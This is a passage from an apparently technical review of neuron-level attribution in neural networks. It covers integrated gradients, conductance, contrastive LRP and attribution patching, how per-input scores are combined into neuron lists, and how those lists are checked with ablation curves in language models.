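Language models also have flat regions of this kind. The slope of a probability $p$ with respect to its score before the softmax is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but below 0.01 at 0.99. A single gradient is therefore small for the answers the model is most confident in.

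Sundararajan and colleagues justified IG with axioms rather than experiments, because they found no experiment that could separate a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or unnatural test inputs. Besides completeness, they required zero scores for inputs that never affect the output, and scores that combine linearly when networks do. They also required implementation invariance, which *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron* (2022) explains as scores depending only on the function, regardless of how it is coded. Sundararajan and colleagues criticized LRP for lacking implementation invariance. A theorem from the economics of cost sharing shows that only methods that integrate gradients along a path satisfy all four requirements, and the straight path is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally.

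The scores still aren't unique, because averaging over several paths also satisfies the axioms and can give a different answer. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, IG with a baseline of zero gives all the credit to $x_1$. The Shapley-Shubik method, which switches on the inputs one at a time and averages over every order, gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

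Implementation invariance is also a weaker guarantee for hidden neurons than for inputs. It applies only to the function from the chosen layer to the output, and two networks with identical outputs can have completely different hidden neurons.

### Moving the path inside the network

There are three ways to apply IG to hidden neurons, and they differ in what moves along the path.

The path can still run through the input. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, took this approach and called the resulting score conductance. It measures how much of the inputs' IG attribution flows through a hidden neuron $h_j$:

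$$\mathrm{Cond}_j(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

with both derivatives taken at the current point on the input path. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplified this. By the chain rule, $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial h_j/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the neuron's activation changes along the path, so

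$$\mathrm{Cond}_j(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{d h_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

Conductance is thus a path method applied to the hidden layer, but the path is usually curved because it depends on how the activations respond as the input changes. Suppose the two neurons respond to one input $x$, with $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$. At $x = 1$ both activations are 1, as before. As $x$ increases from 0, $h_1$ activates immediately, $h_2$ activates only once $x$ passes 0.5, and the output stops rising at $x = 2/3$. Conductance gives $h_1$ a score of 2/3 and $h_2$ a score of 1/3 only because $h_1$ responded earlier.

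The researcher can instead treat a hidden layer as the input and scale all of that layer's activations together, in a straight line from a baseline vector to their actual values. *Interpretability*, an online essay that defends IG, describes this version for attributing activations in one layer to those in another. This method gives the two neurons 0.5 each, regardless of how the lower layers produced their activations.

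The remaining option is to scale a single neuron and hold the others in its layer at their actual values. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, wrote their formula this way. They studied BERT, which fills in a missing word, and scored the feed-forward neurons at the position of the gap. If $\bar w$ is a neuron's actual activation and $P(w)$ is the probability of the correct answer when that neuron has activation $w$, its score is

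$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar w)\, d\alpha$$

where $P'$ is the derivative of $P$.

### The one-neuron score is an ablation

The one-neuron formula reduces to something simpler. Substitute $t = \alpha \bar w$, so that $dt = \bar w\, d\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \int_0^{\bar w} P'(t)\, dt = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

The score is the probability of the answer in the normal run minus its probability when the neuron is set to zero, because the intermediate points cancel out. Running the model once more with the neuron set to zero therefore gives the exact score without computing any gradients. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) writes the formula with a general baseline $w'$ in place of zero, and the same proof then gives $P(\bar w) - P(w')$.

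In the two-neuron example, scaling $h_1$ from 0 to 1 while $h_2$ stays at 1 does not change the output, so the one-neuron score is 0 for each neuron. The table compares the scores with the actual effects of ablation.

| Measure | First neuron | Second neuron | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Basic LRP | 0 | 0 | 0 (the bias gets 1) |
| IG, whole layer scaled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
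| IG, one neuron scaled | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in output after ablation | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zeros in the one-neuron row are correct for removing one neuron at a time. Removing either neuron changes nothing because the other can produce the full output alone, but removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. Someone who deletes only neurons with high one-neuron scores would therefore leave this pair in place. Scaling the whole layer detects the pair, though a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that deleting one neuron would halve the output.

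Scores from removing one neuron at a time can also sum to more than the output. If the output is the product $h_1 h_2$ and both activations are 1, removing either neuron reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each neuron scores 1. Scaling the whole layer gives each neuron 0.5, as it does for the redundant pair, so those scores cannot distinguish redundant neurons from neurons that are both necessary. Ablating the neurons separately and then together can distinguish the two cases.

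Scaling a whole layer only detects redundancy within that layer. If $h_2$ were in a later transformer layer and didn't depend on $h_1$, it would keep the output at 1 while the researcher scaled $h_1$'s layer, and $h_1$ would score 0. Conductance could still detect the pair, since moving the input changes both neurons. But the conductances of a layer's neurons add up to the full change in the output only if all the information must pass through those neurons. A transformer's feed-forward neurons don't meet that condition, because the residual stream also carries information around them.

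Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance, a score that shares credit, with the effect of single ablations in an image classifier. For each of 100 photos, they ablated the ten filters (channels) with the highest conductance, one at a time. The drop in the class score had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance. When they repeated the test with other scores, the correlation was 0.92 for activation times gradient and 0.07 for activation alone. They argue that this comparison favours activation times gradient because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. Removing several filters together is more informative, and on average it took only 3.7 of the classifier's 5,484 filters to change the predicted label.

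They also trained small classifiers on only the top-ranked filters to tell five image labels apart. Across four such tasks, five filters chosen by conductance gave 68.85% accuracy, compared with 56.94% for activation times gradient. With 20 filters, the accuracies were closer, at 87.79% and 84.39%. This second test measures what information a classifier can read from the filters, which may differ from what the network uses.

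Shrikumar and colleagues found less benefit from integrating along the path. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, they took the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from their baseline values, reset them all at once, and compared the actual drop in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for a single gradient times the change in activation. DeepLIFT, a related method that passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network, had a much lower error of 145.7. Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the actual drop only when every neuron in the layer is reset. Shrikumar and colleagues caution that the single gradient may not do as well elsewhere, since it fails wherever the output has flattened.

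### Which version published code computes

Dai and colleagues' formula scales one neuron at a time, but their running time suggests that their program scaled all the neurons in a layer together. BERT-base has 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, or 36,864 neurons. They used 20 steps along each path and nine prompts per fact. Separate paths for every neuron would take 9 × 36,864 × 20, or about 6.6 million, gradient calculations per fact. At their reported average of 13.3 seconds per fact, that would be about 500,000 calculations a second, which is implausibly fast for the graphics cards they used. One shared path per layer would take only 2,160 calculations per fact, or about 160 a second.

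The running time of *knowledge neurons*, an open-source replication, also suggests that neurons don't each get a separate path. Its documentation gives an estimate of "a day or so" on one good graphics card to find and test the neurons for a whole dataset. Dai and colleagues count 253,448 prompts in that dataset, so finishing in a day with a separate path for each neuron would require over two million gradient calculations a second.

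Running times are indirect evidence, but if the inference is right, published knowledge-neuron scores divide credit among the neurons of a layer, whereas the printed formula implies that they measure ablation effects. If so, two redundant neurons can both score highly. For GPT models, whose answers may consist of several tokens, the replication computes IG for each answer token and averages the results.

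"Neuron Integrated Gradients" refers to two different quantities. Shrikumar and colleagues use the name for their version of conductance. Captum, a software library for attribution, has a function called NeuronIntegratedGradients that divides one neuron's activation among the inputs. It therefore shows which inputs activated the neuron, not how much the neuron contributed to the output.

### Step error

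A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the path into $m$ equal steps and take the gradient at the end of each, as do Dai and colleagues. With four steps, the points are at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In the two-neuron example with the whole layer scaled, the gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the other three (software usually sets the gradient of ReLU to 0 at the kink). Each neuron therefore scores 0.25, half the correct value. Taking the gradient in the middle of each step, at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, gives exactly 0.5.

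With end points and an even number of steps, each neuron in the example scores $0.5 - 1/m$. Twenty steps give 0.45, so the total is still 10% too low, and 40 steps reduce the shortfall to 5%. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually kept the error within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise checking that the scores add up to the change in the output and adding steps if they don't. This check can miss errors that cancel, such as when one neuron scores too high and another too low by the same amount.

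### Choosing a baseline

A neuron's score also depends on the baseline, the point where the path starts. The table lists the toy zebra classifier's IG scores for "zebra" on the zebra photo, computed from three baselines.

| Baseline | Stripe neuron | Constant neuron | Idle neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Average of the two photos | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Horse photo | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

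A zero baseline compares the actual run with one in which every neuron in the layer is set to zero. That suits neurons that are normally inactive, but it can給 a constant neuron a positive or negative attribution even though its value is the same for every input. An average baseline removes this effect and measures what is unusual about the input. The horse photo is a counterfactual baseline, used to explain why the network gave this zebra score rather than the one it gives a chosen alternative. The totals differ because each is the zebra score for the input minus the zebra score at that baseline.

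For inputs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because someone can imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant", and attributions computed from that baseline would partly reflect the alteration. They found that an all-zero vector works for text, although it matches no real word, because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. That reason is specific to word vectors and doesn't justify a zero baseline for hidden neurons. The choice can matter a lot inside a network. When Sun and colleagues changed the very large residual-stream values in LLaMA2-7B, setting them to zero damaged the model, but setting them to their averages did not.

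A baseline of average activations can also hide an effect. If the two redundant neurons each have an average activation of 0.5, their sum at the baseline is 1, so the output is already at its maximum and both neurons score 0. Averaging the scores over several baselines is different from using one averaged baseline. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that with random baselines the scores add up to the output minus the mean baseline output. If both activations are 0 on half of the baseline inputs and 1 on the other half, the averaged scores are 0.25 each. They add up to 0.5, which is the output of 1 minus the mean baseline output of 0.5.

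### Cost

The amount of computation each version needs depends on how many neurons can share a path. The table shows the computation for one prompt in BERT-base with 20 steps.

| Method | Calculations for all 36,864 neurons |
|---|---|
| Single gradient | 1 gradient |
| Conductance | 20 gradients |
| IG, one path per layer | 240 gradients |
| IG, one path per neuron | 737,280 gradients |
| Ablating each neuron separately | 36,864 runs without gradients |

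The one-neuron formula therefore takes the most computation to get a result that ablation gives exactly. Conductance takes little computation because a single backward pass gives the gradients for every hidden neuron. Dhamdhere and colleagues' original program was much slower and limited their ablation test to 100 images. Shrikumar and colleagues' simplified formula removes this obstacle.

Larger models require more computation. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* cites several studies that found repeated forward and backward passes impractical for the millions of neurons in such models. Most large searches therefore start with an estimate that takes less computation.

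### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, the estimate that relevance patching modifies, cuts the path down to one gradient. If $M$ is the output number of interest and patching changes a component's activation from $a$ to $a + \delta$, the estimated effect is

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

Exact activation patching measures the true effect, $M(a + \delta) - M(a)$. The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate. In the two-neuron network with $h_2 = 0$ and $h_1 = 2$, the output is 1 and depends entirely on $h_1$. Setting $h_1$ to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at $h_1 = 2$ is 0, so the estimate is 0. Raising $h_1$ from 0 to 2 increases the output by 1, but the gradient at $h_1 = 0$ is 1, so the estimate is 2, twice the true effect.

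Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed this error with a Taylor expansion:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output, which describe how the gradient changes as the activation changes. $H$ would be enormous for a large model, but the correction only needs the product $H\delta$, which takes one more backward pass. In the experiments, most of the error came from the rest of the network rather than from the curvature of the component's own activation function. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for local curvature alone left errors above 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

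The method splits a large change in activation into several smaller steps and corrects each one. The table gives some of the results for attention heads. The name task is the one from the relevance-patching test. The error is averaged over the five heads with the largest true effects and given as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | IG, ten steps |
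|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | too costly |

On the name task, the five-step correction removes most of the error in GPT-2 and Qwen. The single-step version more than doubles the error in Pythia-410M, where the change in activation is too large for one Taylor step. Zhang and Wang say that a single correction reduces errors on attention heads by 72–90%, but most of the reductions in their main comparison are smaller.

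For Llama-3.1-8B, they estimate that scoring each head with ten-step IG would take about 25 days per task on one GPU. Their single-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 hours on the tasks with larger models. They reduced the computation further by correcting only components whose second-order term is large relative to the first estimate. On the name task in GPT-2, this kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

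The five-step correction is least accurate on facts, where errors of 32–64% remained across the five models tested. This is surprising because the proof for a single neuron also applies to a single attention head, so the exact integral along the head's own path equals the effect of patching it. Both IG and the multi-step correction should approach the true value as the number of steps grows, but they level off at nearly the same error. This suggests that much of the remaining error on facts comes from something other than using too few steps, unless the output changes very sharply between steps.

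The correction also does little for feed-forward neurons measured after their activation function, the kind ranked in most work on facts. It reduced errors for these neurons by only 2–7%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to nearly linear behaviour beyond that point, which would leave little curvature to correct. But a small improvement doesn't show that the original estimates were good, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that plain attribution patching agreed poorly with exact patching for feed-forward outputs in several models. The correction can't reveal redundant neurons either, because it improves the estimate for one component at a time. In the two-neuron example with both activations at 1, the correct value for each neuron on its own is still zero.

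## Turning scores into a list of neurons

LRP and IG score a neuron on one input at a time. To list the neurons responsible for a class, a researcher has to combine scores from many inputs and choose a cutoff. Different ways of doing this can produce quite different lists from the same scores. Suppose three neurons get the following scores on three zebra photos. The last column gives each neuron's average score on photos of other classes.

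| Neuron | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Average | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ranking by average score gives the order 1, 2, 3. Counting how often each neuron has the highest score puts neuron 2 first, because it leads on two photos and neuron 1 on only one. Subtracting the scores on other classes leaves 3, 0 and 1, so the neurons rank 1, 3, 2. None of these rules puts neuron 3 first, although it is the only neuron that contributes to every zebra photo and to no other class.

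### Which output to explain

Standard LRP starts from the score of a single class. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) describes this as explaining the prediction "in isolation from other classes". A neuron can therefore rank highly even if it raises the scores of other classes just as much.

For example, a classifier with three classes might score a photo of a zebra at a waterhole. A leg neuron adds 3 to the zebra score and 4 to the horse score, a stripe neuron adds 2 to the zebra score, and a water neuron adds 1 to the boat score. The totals are 5 for zebra, 4 for horse and 1 for boat. If the researcher explains the zebra score, the leg neuron ranks above the stripe neuron, 3 to 2. If they explain the margin of zebra over horse, the leg neuron scores −1 and the stripe neuron still scores 2.

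Explaining a probability also compares classes, because the softmax divides a total of one among them. With $z_n$ for the score of class $n$, $p_n$ for its probability and $t$ for the target class, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_n} = \begin{cases} p_t(1-p_t) & \text{if } n = t \\ -p_t\,p_n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A rival class therefore counts against the target in proportion to its own probability. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, argued that research on explanations had not clearly distinguished class scores from probabilities. According to Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Wang and Wang's method contrasts classes by starting the backward pass after the softmax instead of before it.

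The gradient of a probability is small when the network predicts with high confidence, so examples with low-confidence predictions can dominate an average of single-gradient scores.

### Contrastive LRP

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) showed in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* that ordinary LRP can separate classes poorly. On photos with both a zebra and an elephant, its heatmaps for the two classes were almost identical. Gu, Yang and Tresp attribute this to the neurons that relevance passes through. In a ReLU network, relevance flows only through neurons that are active on the photo, and the same neurons are active whichever class the backward pass starts from. The amounts of relevance differ between classes, but the overall pattern is nearly the same.

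Their remedy, contrastive LRP, runs a second backward pass for the opposite of the target class and subtracts the result:

$$R^{\text{contrast}} = \max(0,\; R - R^{\text{opposite}})$$

In one version, the second pass starts with the target's score divided equally among all the other classes. The other version reverses the sign of the weights leading into the target class, so that the second pass traces the neurons that lowered its score. Both passes start with the same total, so if relevance is conserved, they don't need rescaling before the subtraction.

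Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019) pointed out in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* that equal division can penalize the wrong classes. They start the backward pass from the softmax gradient instead. The table shows the results of each choice for the waterhole photo, using the basic LRP rule and keeping negative scores.

| Starting point | Zebra output | Horse output | Boat output | Leg neuron | Stripe neuron |
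|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra score | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Zebra minus horse | 5 | −4 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Equal division | 5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Softmax gradient | 0.201 | −0.191 | −0.010 | −0.07 | 0.08 |

Dividing the penalty equally puts half of it on "boat", which has a probability of only 1.3%. With a thousand classes, the horse output would get a penalty of just 5/999, and the leg neuron would rank first again.

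Both contrastive methods have been tested mostly on pixel scores. Gu and colleagues blanked out a small patch around the highest-scoring pixel and measured the drop in the class's activation. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, the drop was 0.162 for ordinary LRP and 0.209 and 0.203 for the two contrastive versions. The gain was much smaller in VGG-16, where the drop was 0.371 for ordinary LRP and 0.384 and 0.391 for the contrastive versions. Iwana and colleagues found that their version isolated the target object better than the alternatives, but it did poorly when the object filled the picture or was a minor part of it. A researcher can get contrastive scores for hidden neurons by stopping both passes at the chosen layer, but these tests don't show that such scores produce better lists of neurons.

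### Which tokens to score

In a language model, the number to explain is often the loss on a text, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual tokens. The researcher has to choose which tokens to include in the loss. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, found that when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the final answer alone gives almost no signal.

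Mishra tested four models on grade-school maths problems: two DeepSeek models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, distilled from a larger reasoning model, and two ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. When the reasoning was included, the loss on the answer was at most 0.0036, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.6%. The reasoning usually states the answer, so the model only has to copy it. Removing the reasoning raised the loss by 1.24 to 1.65.

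The study scored attention heads by ablation rather than by LRP or IG. Mishra replaced each head's output with its average over 128 correctly solved problems, used the rise in loss as the head's score, and then pruned the lowest-scoring heads. In the two smaller models, pruning 12–13% of the heads by answer-token scores left accuracy 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower than pruning the same number by reasoning-token scores. In the 7-billion-parameter models, the differences were 20.5 and −1.1 points, with margins of error too wide to draw a conclusion.

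Scoring the answer with the reasoning removed avoids the problem of near-certain answers, but pruning by those scores did about as badly, 27.6 and 35.9 points behind pruning by the reasoning-token scores in the smaller models. Near-certainty therefore can't be the whole explanation. A simpler explanation is that accuracy depends on the heads that produce the reasoning, and a loss on the answer tokens doesn't measure how much those heads contribute to the reasoning.

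Loss can also be a poor measure of the ability someone cares about. In the larger Qwen model, pruning by answer-token scores led to lower accuracy but also to a slightly lower loss on the reasoning text, although this accuracy difference is one of the uncertain ones.

### Examples and comparison sets

A neuron that responds only to zebra foals will be missing from the list unless one of the photos shows a foal. Choosing only examples that the network gets right, as Mishra did, narrows the list to neurons that matter when the network succeeds.

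To tell whether a neuron is specific to zebras, the researcher needs a comparison set, such as photos of other animals, and not just more photos of zebras. Comparing zebras with horses removes neurons for legs and fur from the list, which a comparison with boats would leave in. For a language model, the researcher can compare harmful prompts with benign ones.

The researcher also has to choose which output to explain on the comparison photos. On a horse photo, a neuron's score for "zebra" measures whether it pushes towards the wrong class, while its score for "horse" measures whether the network uses it to recognize horses. Someone who wants to delete zebras and keep horses needs the "horse" score.

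Subtraction may leave little signal if the two sets of inputs rely on mostly the same parts. Mishra calculated "reasoning-specific" scores by taking each part's importance on reasoning text and subtracting its importance on matched text without reasoning. For attention heads, the new ranking differed from the original about as much as new rankings from separate halves of the data differed from each other, so there was no evidence of a distinct set of reasoning heads.

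The result for feed-forward neurons is harder to interpret. Ablating the top 1% by reasoning-specific score raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the top 1% by original score. The increases were 0.98 and 1.31 at 5%, and 1.47 and 1.68 at 10%, while ablating random groups raised the loss by at most 0.085. Mishra concludes that reasoning-specific scores are worse for deciding which neurons to protect from pruning. The figures support this, but a smaller effect on reasoning is expected because subtraction is meant to drop neurons that matter for everything, including reasoning. Someone trying to remove an ability mainly needs to compare how much ablating each list damages performance on other text, and these figures cover only the damage to reasoning.

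### Counting across images

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation*, combined images by counting. They wanted to remove a class from an image classifier without using its training data, so they took images of the class from the test set: 36 for the digit 1 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 33 for a class in mini-ImageNet. For each image, they ran LRP and noted the $k$ neurons with the highest relevance in one fully connected layer, where every neuron receives input from the whole layer below. Neuron $p$ then gets the count

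$$C(p) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\,p \text{ is among the top } k \text{ on image } x_j\,\big]$$

where $n$ is the number of images and the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Neurons with the highest counts go at the top of the list.

Counting limits the influence of a single odd image. Neuron 1's score of 9 adds one to its count, just as a score of 3 would have. But counting ignores real differences in size, and its results depend on $k$. In the three-neuron example, $k = 1$ gives counts of 1, 2 and 0, while $k = 2$ gives 1, 3 and 2, which moves neuron 3 from last place to second. With $k = 3$, every neuron gets a count of 3, so they all tie. Chang, Zhu and colleagues saw a large effect of $k$ on MNIST, where disconnecting about 12% of the layer cut accuracy on the digit to 13% with $k = 50$ but only to 89% with $k = 100$.

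The rule doesn't compare the class with others, so a neuron that helps with every class can reach the top of the list, as neuron 2 does. Chang, Zhu and colleagues accept that classes share neurons, but their counts don't show which ones are shared. Running the same count on other classes would show this.

### Sharing across prompts

Dai and colleagues had a similar problem with facts. A prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is" activates neurons for grammar and common phrases as well as any neurons tied to the fact. They assumed that different wordings of a fact share the neurons that express it but not the others, and they turned this into a rule with two cut-offs:

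1. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score.
2. Across all prompts for the fact, keep the neurons that passed the first step on more than a given share of them.

Dai and colleagues started the share at 70%. For each type of fact, they then raised or lowered it five percentage points at a time until the average list had between two and five neurons. The final lists averaged 4.13 neurons per fact, but they had set that range in advance, so the number isn't evidence that a model uses about four neurons for a fact.

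The three zebra photos can stand in for three prompts. The first cut-off is 1.8 on photo 1 and 0.4 on the others, so neuron 1 passes on one photo, neuron 2 on all three and neuron 3 on two. A required share of 70% leaves only neuron 2 on the list. Lowering the share one step to 65% adds neuron 3, which passed on two-thirds of the photos. Setting the first cut-off at 0.1 times the highest score also adds neuron 3. *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning* (2025), a study of text-retrieval models, uses that value and also counts how often each neuron passes.

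The rule may also keep neurons that have little to do with the particular fact. Every prompt about Ireland's capital has "Dublin" as its answer, so a neuron that promotes "Dublin" in any context could qualify on all of them. Dai and colleagues compared the lists for different facts and found that two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, or about 30% of a typical list, while facts of different types shared only 0.09. When they ranked neurons by activation alone, the overlaps were 2.85 and 1.92. Attribution therefore gave much more specific lists, but some of the listed neurons seem to belong to a type of fact rather than to one fact.

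In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption behind the rule. They made a separate list of neurons for each wording of a fact, then divided the number of neurons on more than one list by the number on at least one list. They classed a fact as inconsistent if this consistency score fell below a fixed threshold. In LLaMA3-8B, a newer language model from Meta, 77% of facts were inconsistent under all three of the IG-based methods they tried. The percentage depends on the threshold, but the scores were low throughout. With Dai and colleagues' method, they averaged 0.03 for inconsistent facts and only 0.16 for the rest.

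Chen and colleagues conclude that many lists are specific to one wording of a fact rather than to the fact itself. Errors in the attribution scores could also make the lists differ, although random error is a less likely explanation because three related methods agree. When a fact's lists differ, keeping only the neurons that appear on most of them can leave almost none, while keeping every neuron that appears on any of them produces a long list.

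As a compromise, Chen and colleagues reward a high average and penalize variation between wordings:

$$\mathrm{CAS} = \beta_1 \mu - \beta_2 \sigma$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of a neuron's activation scores over the wordings, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and the researcher chooses the two weights. With both weights at 1, the neurons in the zebra example score −1.24, 2 and 1. Neuron 1 falls to last place because its standard deviation of 4.24 exceeds its mean of 3.

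### Positive and negative scores

The counting and sharing rules both keep only the highest positive scores. This works for finding neurons whose removal should lower the output, since removing a neuron with a negative score will often raise it. But a neuron that suppresses "zebra" whenever it detects a saddle also holds something the network has learned about zebras, and both rules leave it out.

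Ranking by absolute score includes neurons with large negative scores, but it matters whether the absolute value is taken before or after averaging across photos. A neuron that scores 4 on one photo and −4 on another has an average score of 0 but an average absolute score of 4. Averaging first would drop this neuron, even though the network uses it heavily on both photos.

### Neurons, channels or groups

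Larger units tend to get larger scores because they combine more parts. A channel's score, for example, adds up relevance from every position in the image, so ranking channels against single neurons in a fully connected layer favours the channels, even if each position matters less than a single neuron does.

The effects of small units may be too small to measure. Mishra examined this in the smaller DeepSeek model, which has 250,880 feed-forward neurons. Ablating one neuron changed the loss by a median of 0.000024, less than the 0.0001 that rounding error could produce. Mishra also scored the neurons on two separate halves of the examples and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement.

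| Neurons in each group | Correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

Rankings became reproducible only at about 100 neurons per group. Individual effects also failed to predict group effects. Ablating 100 neurons together raised the loss in 45 of 50 groups, but the sum of their separate effects was negative in all 50. Mishra attributes this to cancellation among neurons. A small measurement bias could also contribute, since each separate effect is below the rounding error and the sum includes 100 of them.

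This result is a reason for caution about ranking typical neurons by their effect on a broad ability. A few neurons could still have large effects that a median would hide, and recalling one capital city may depend on far fewer neurons than arithmetic does. The neuron results come from one model family and one kind of task. Mishra also estimated neuron effects with attribution patching, but the estimates had a correlation of only 0.65 with the effects measured by ablation, too low to pass the study's own check for individual neurons.

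Grouping neurons makes measurement easier but the list less precise. If five neurons in a group of 100 matter, the other 95 go on the list too, and an edit to the group will change all 100.

### Where to end the list

A cut-off set as a fraction of the highest score, such as Dai and colleagues' 0.2, depends heavily on one neuron. If neuron 1 had scored 11 on photo 1 instead of 9, the cut-off would have risen from 1.8 to 2.2 and excluded neuron 2, whose score hadn't changed. Selecting a fixed number or percentage of neurons avoids this but always returns some, even when none stands out.

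In a simple chain of layers, LRP's conservation rule gives each layer the same total relevance. If the neurons in a layer share it equally, each gets a tenth in a layer of ten and a thousandth in a layer of a thousand. A single cut-off for the whole network will therefore favour small layers and layers in which a few neurons hold most of the relevance, whether or not those layers matter more to the class. Chang, Zhu and colleagues avoid comparing layers by choosing one in advance, so their list can't provide evidence about which layer holds the class.

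## Testing whether the listed neurons affect the output

If a network relies on the listed neurons for a class, removing them should hurt its performance on that class more than removing other neurons does. Ablation can test this whichever method produced the list. But the same list can look excellent or useless depending on which neurons are removed for comparison.

### Ablation curves and their controls

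To draw an ablation curve, a researcher ranks a network's units by score, removes them a few per cent at a time starting with the lowest-ranked, and plots the damage to the output at each step. They then restore the network and repeat this from the top of the ranking. If the ranking is good, the lowest-first curve stays flat until many units have been removed, while the highest-first curve rises immediately. Achtibat and colleagues compared rankings of input tokens this way.

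In the toy zebra classifier, ranking the neurons by absolute score puts the idle neuron lowest, then the constant neuron, then the stripe neuron. The intact network gives a zebra score of 2.5. Removing the neurons one at a time in that order gives scores of 2.5, 3 and 0, while the opposite order gives −0.5, 0 and 0. Both orders start with the intact network and end with all three neurons removed, so only the intermediate scores can show whether the ranking is good.

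Pruning depends on correctly identifying the lowest-ranked neurons and localization on correctly identifying the highest-ranked ones, so a method can work well for one and badly for the other.

Removing almost any large set of units does some damage, so the researcher also removes the same number of units at random for comparison. Some layers tolerate losses better than others, so a method can outperform this control by taking its "unimportant" units from the tolerant layers, even if its choices within those layers are no better than random. A layer-matched control rules this out. If a list has 90 units from layer 3 and 10 from layer 20, the control removes 90 random units from layer 3 and 10 from layer 20. A list that does no better than this control has identified layers but not individual units within them.

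### Seven rankings in five language models

Eswar, Seth and colleagues measured both curves on three LLaMA models from Meta, one Qwen model from Alibaba and one Gemma model from Google in their July 2026 audit, *Faithfulness to Refusal*. They removed rows of weight matrices by setting each row and its bias to zero. Each row produces one number in the matrix's output, so zeroing the row fixes that number at zero for every input. Depending on the matrix, the number feeds a single feed-forward neuron or is one entry of an attention vector or of the layer's output.

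They ranked the rows in seven ways:

- at random
- by the average size of the row's weights
- by Wanda, a pruning score that multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input
- by mean activation, the average absolute value of the row's output
- by LRP, in the AttnLRP version
- by IG, with 16 steps from a baseline of zero
- by a combined ranking, which averages each row's LRP and IG ranks

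For the methods that need data, Eswar and colleagues scored the rows using 128 short Wikipedia passages. They pooled the rows from all layers into one ranking, zeroed them in steps of 5%, and measured perplexity on other Wikipedia text. The table shows the results of zeroing the lowest-scoring rows first in LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 before any rows are zeroed.

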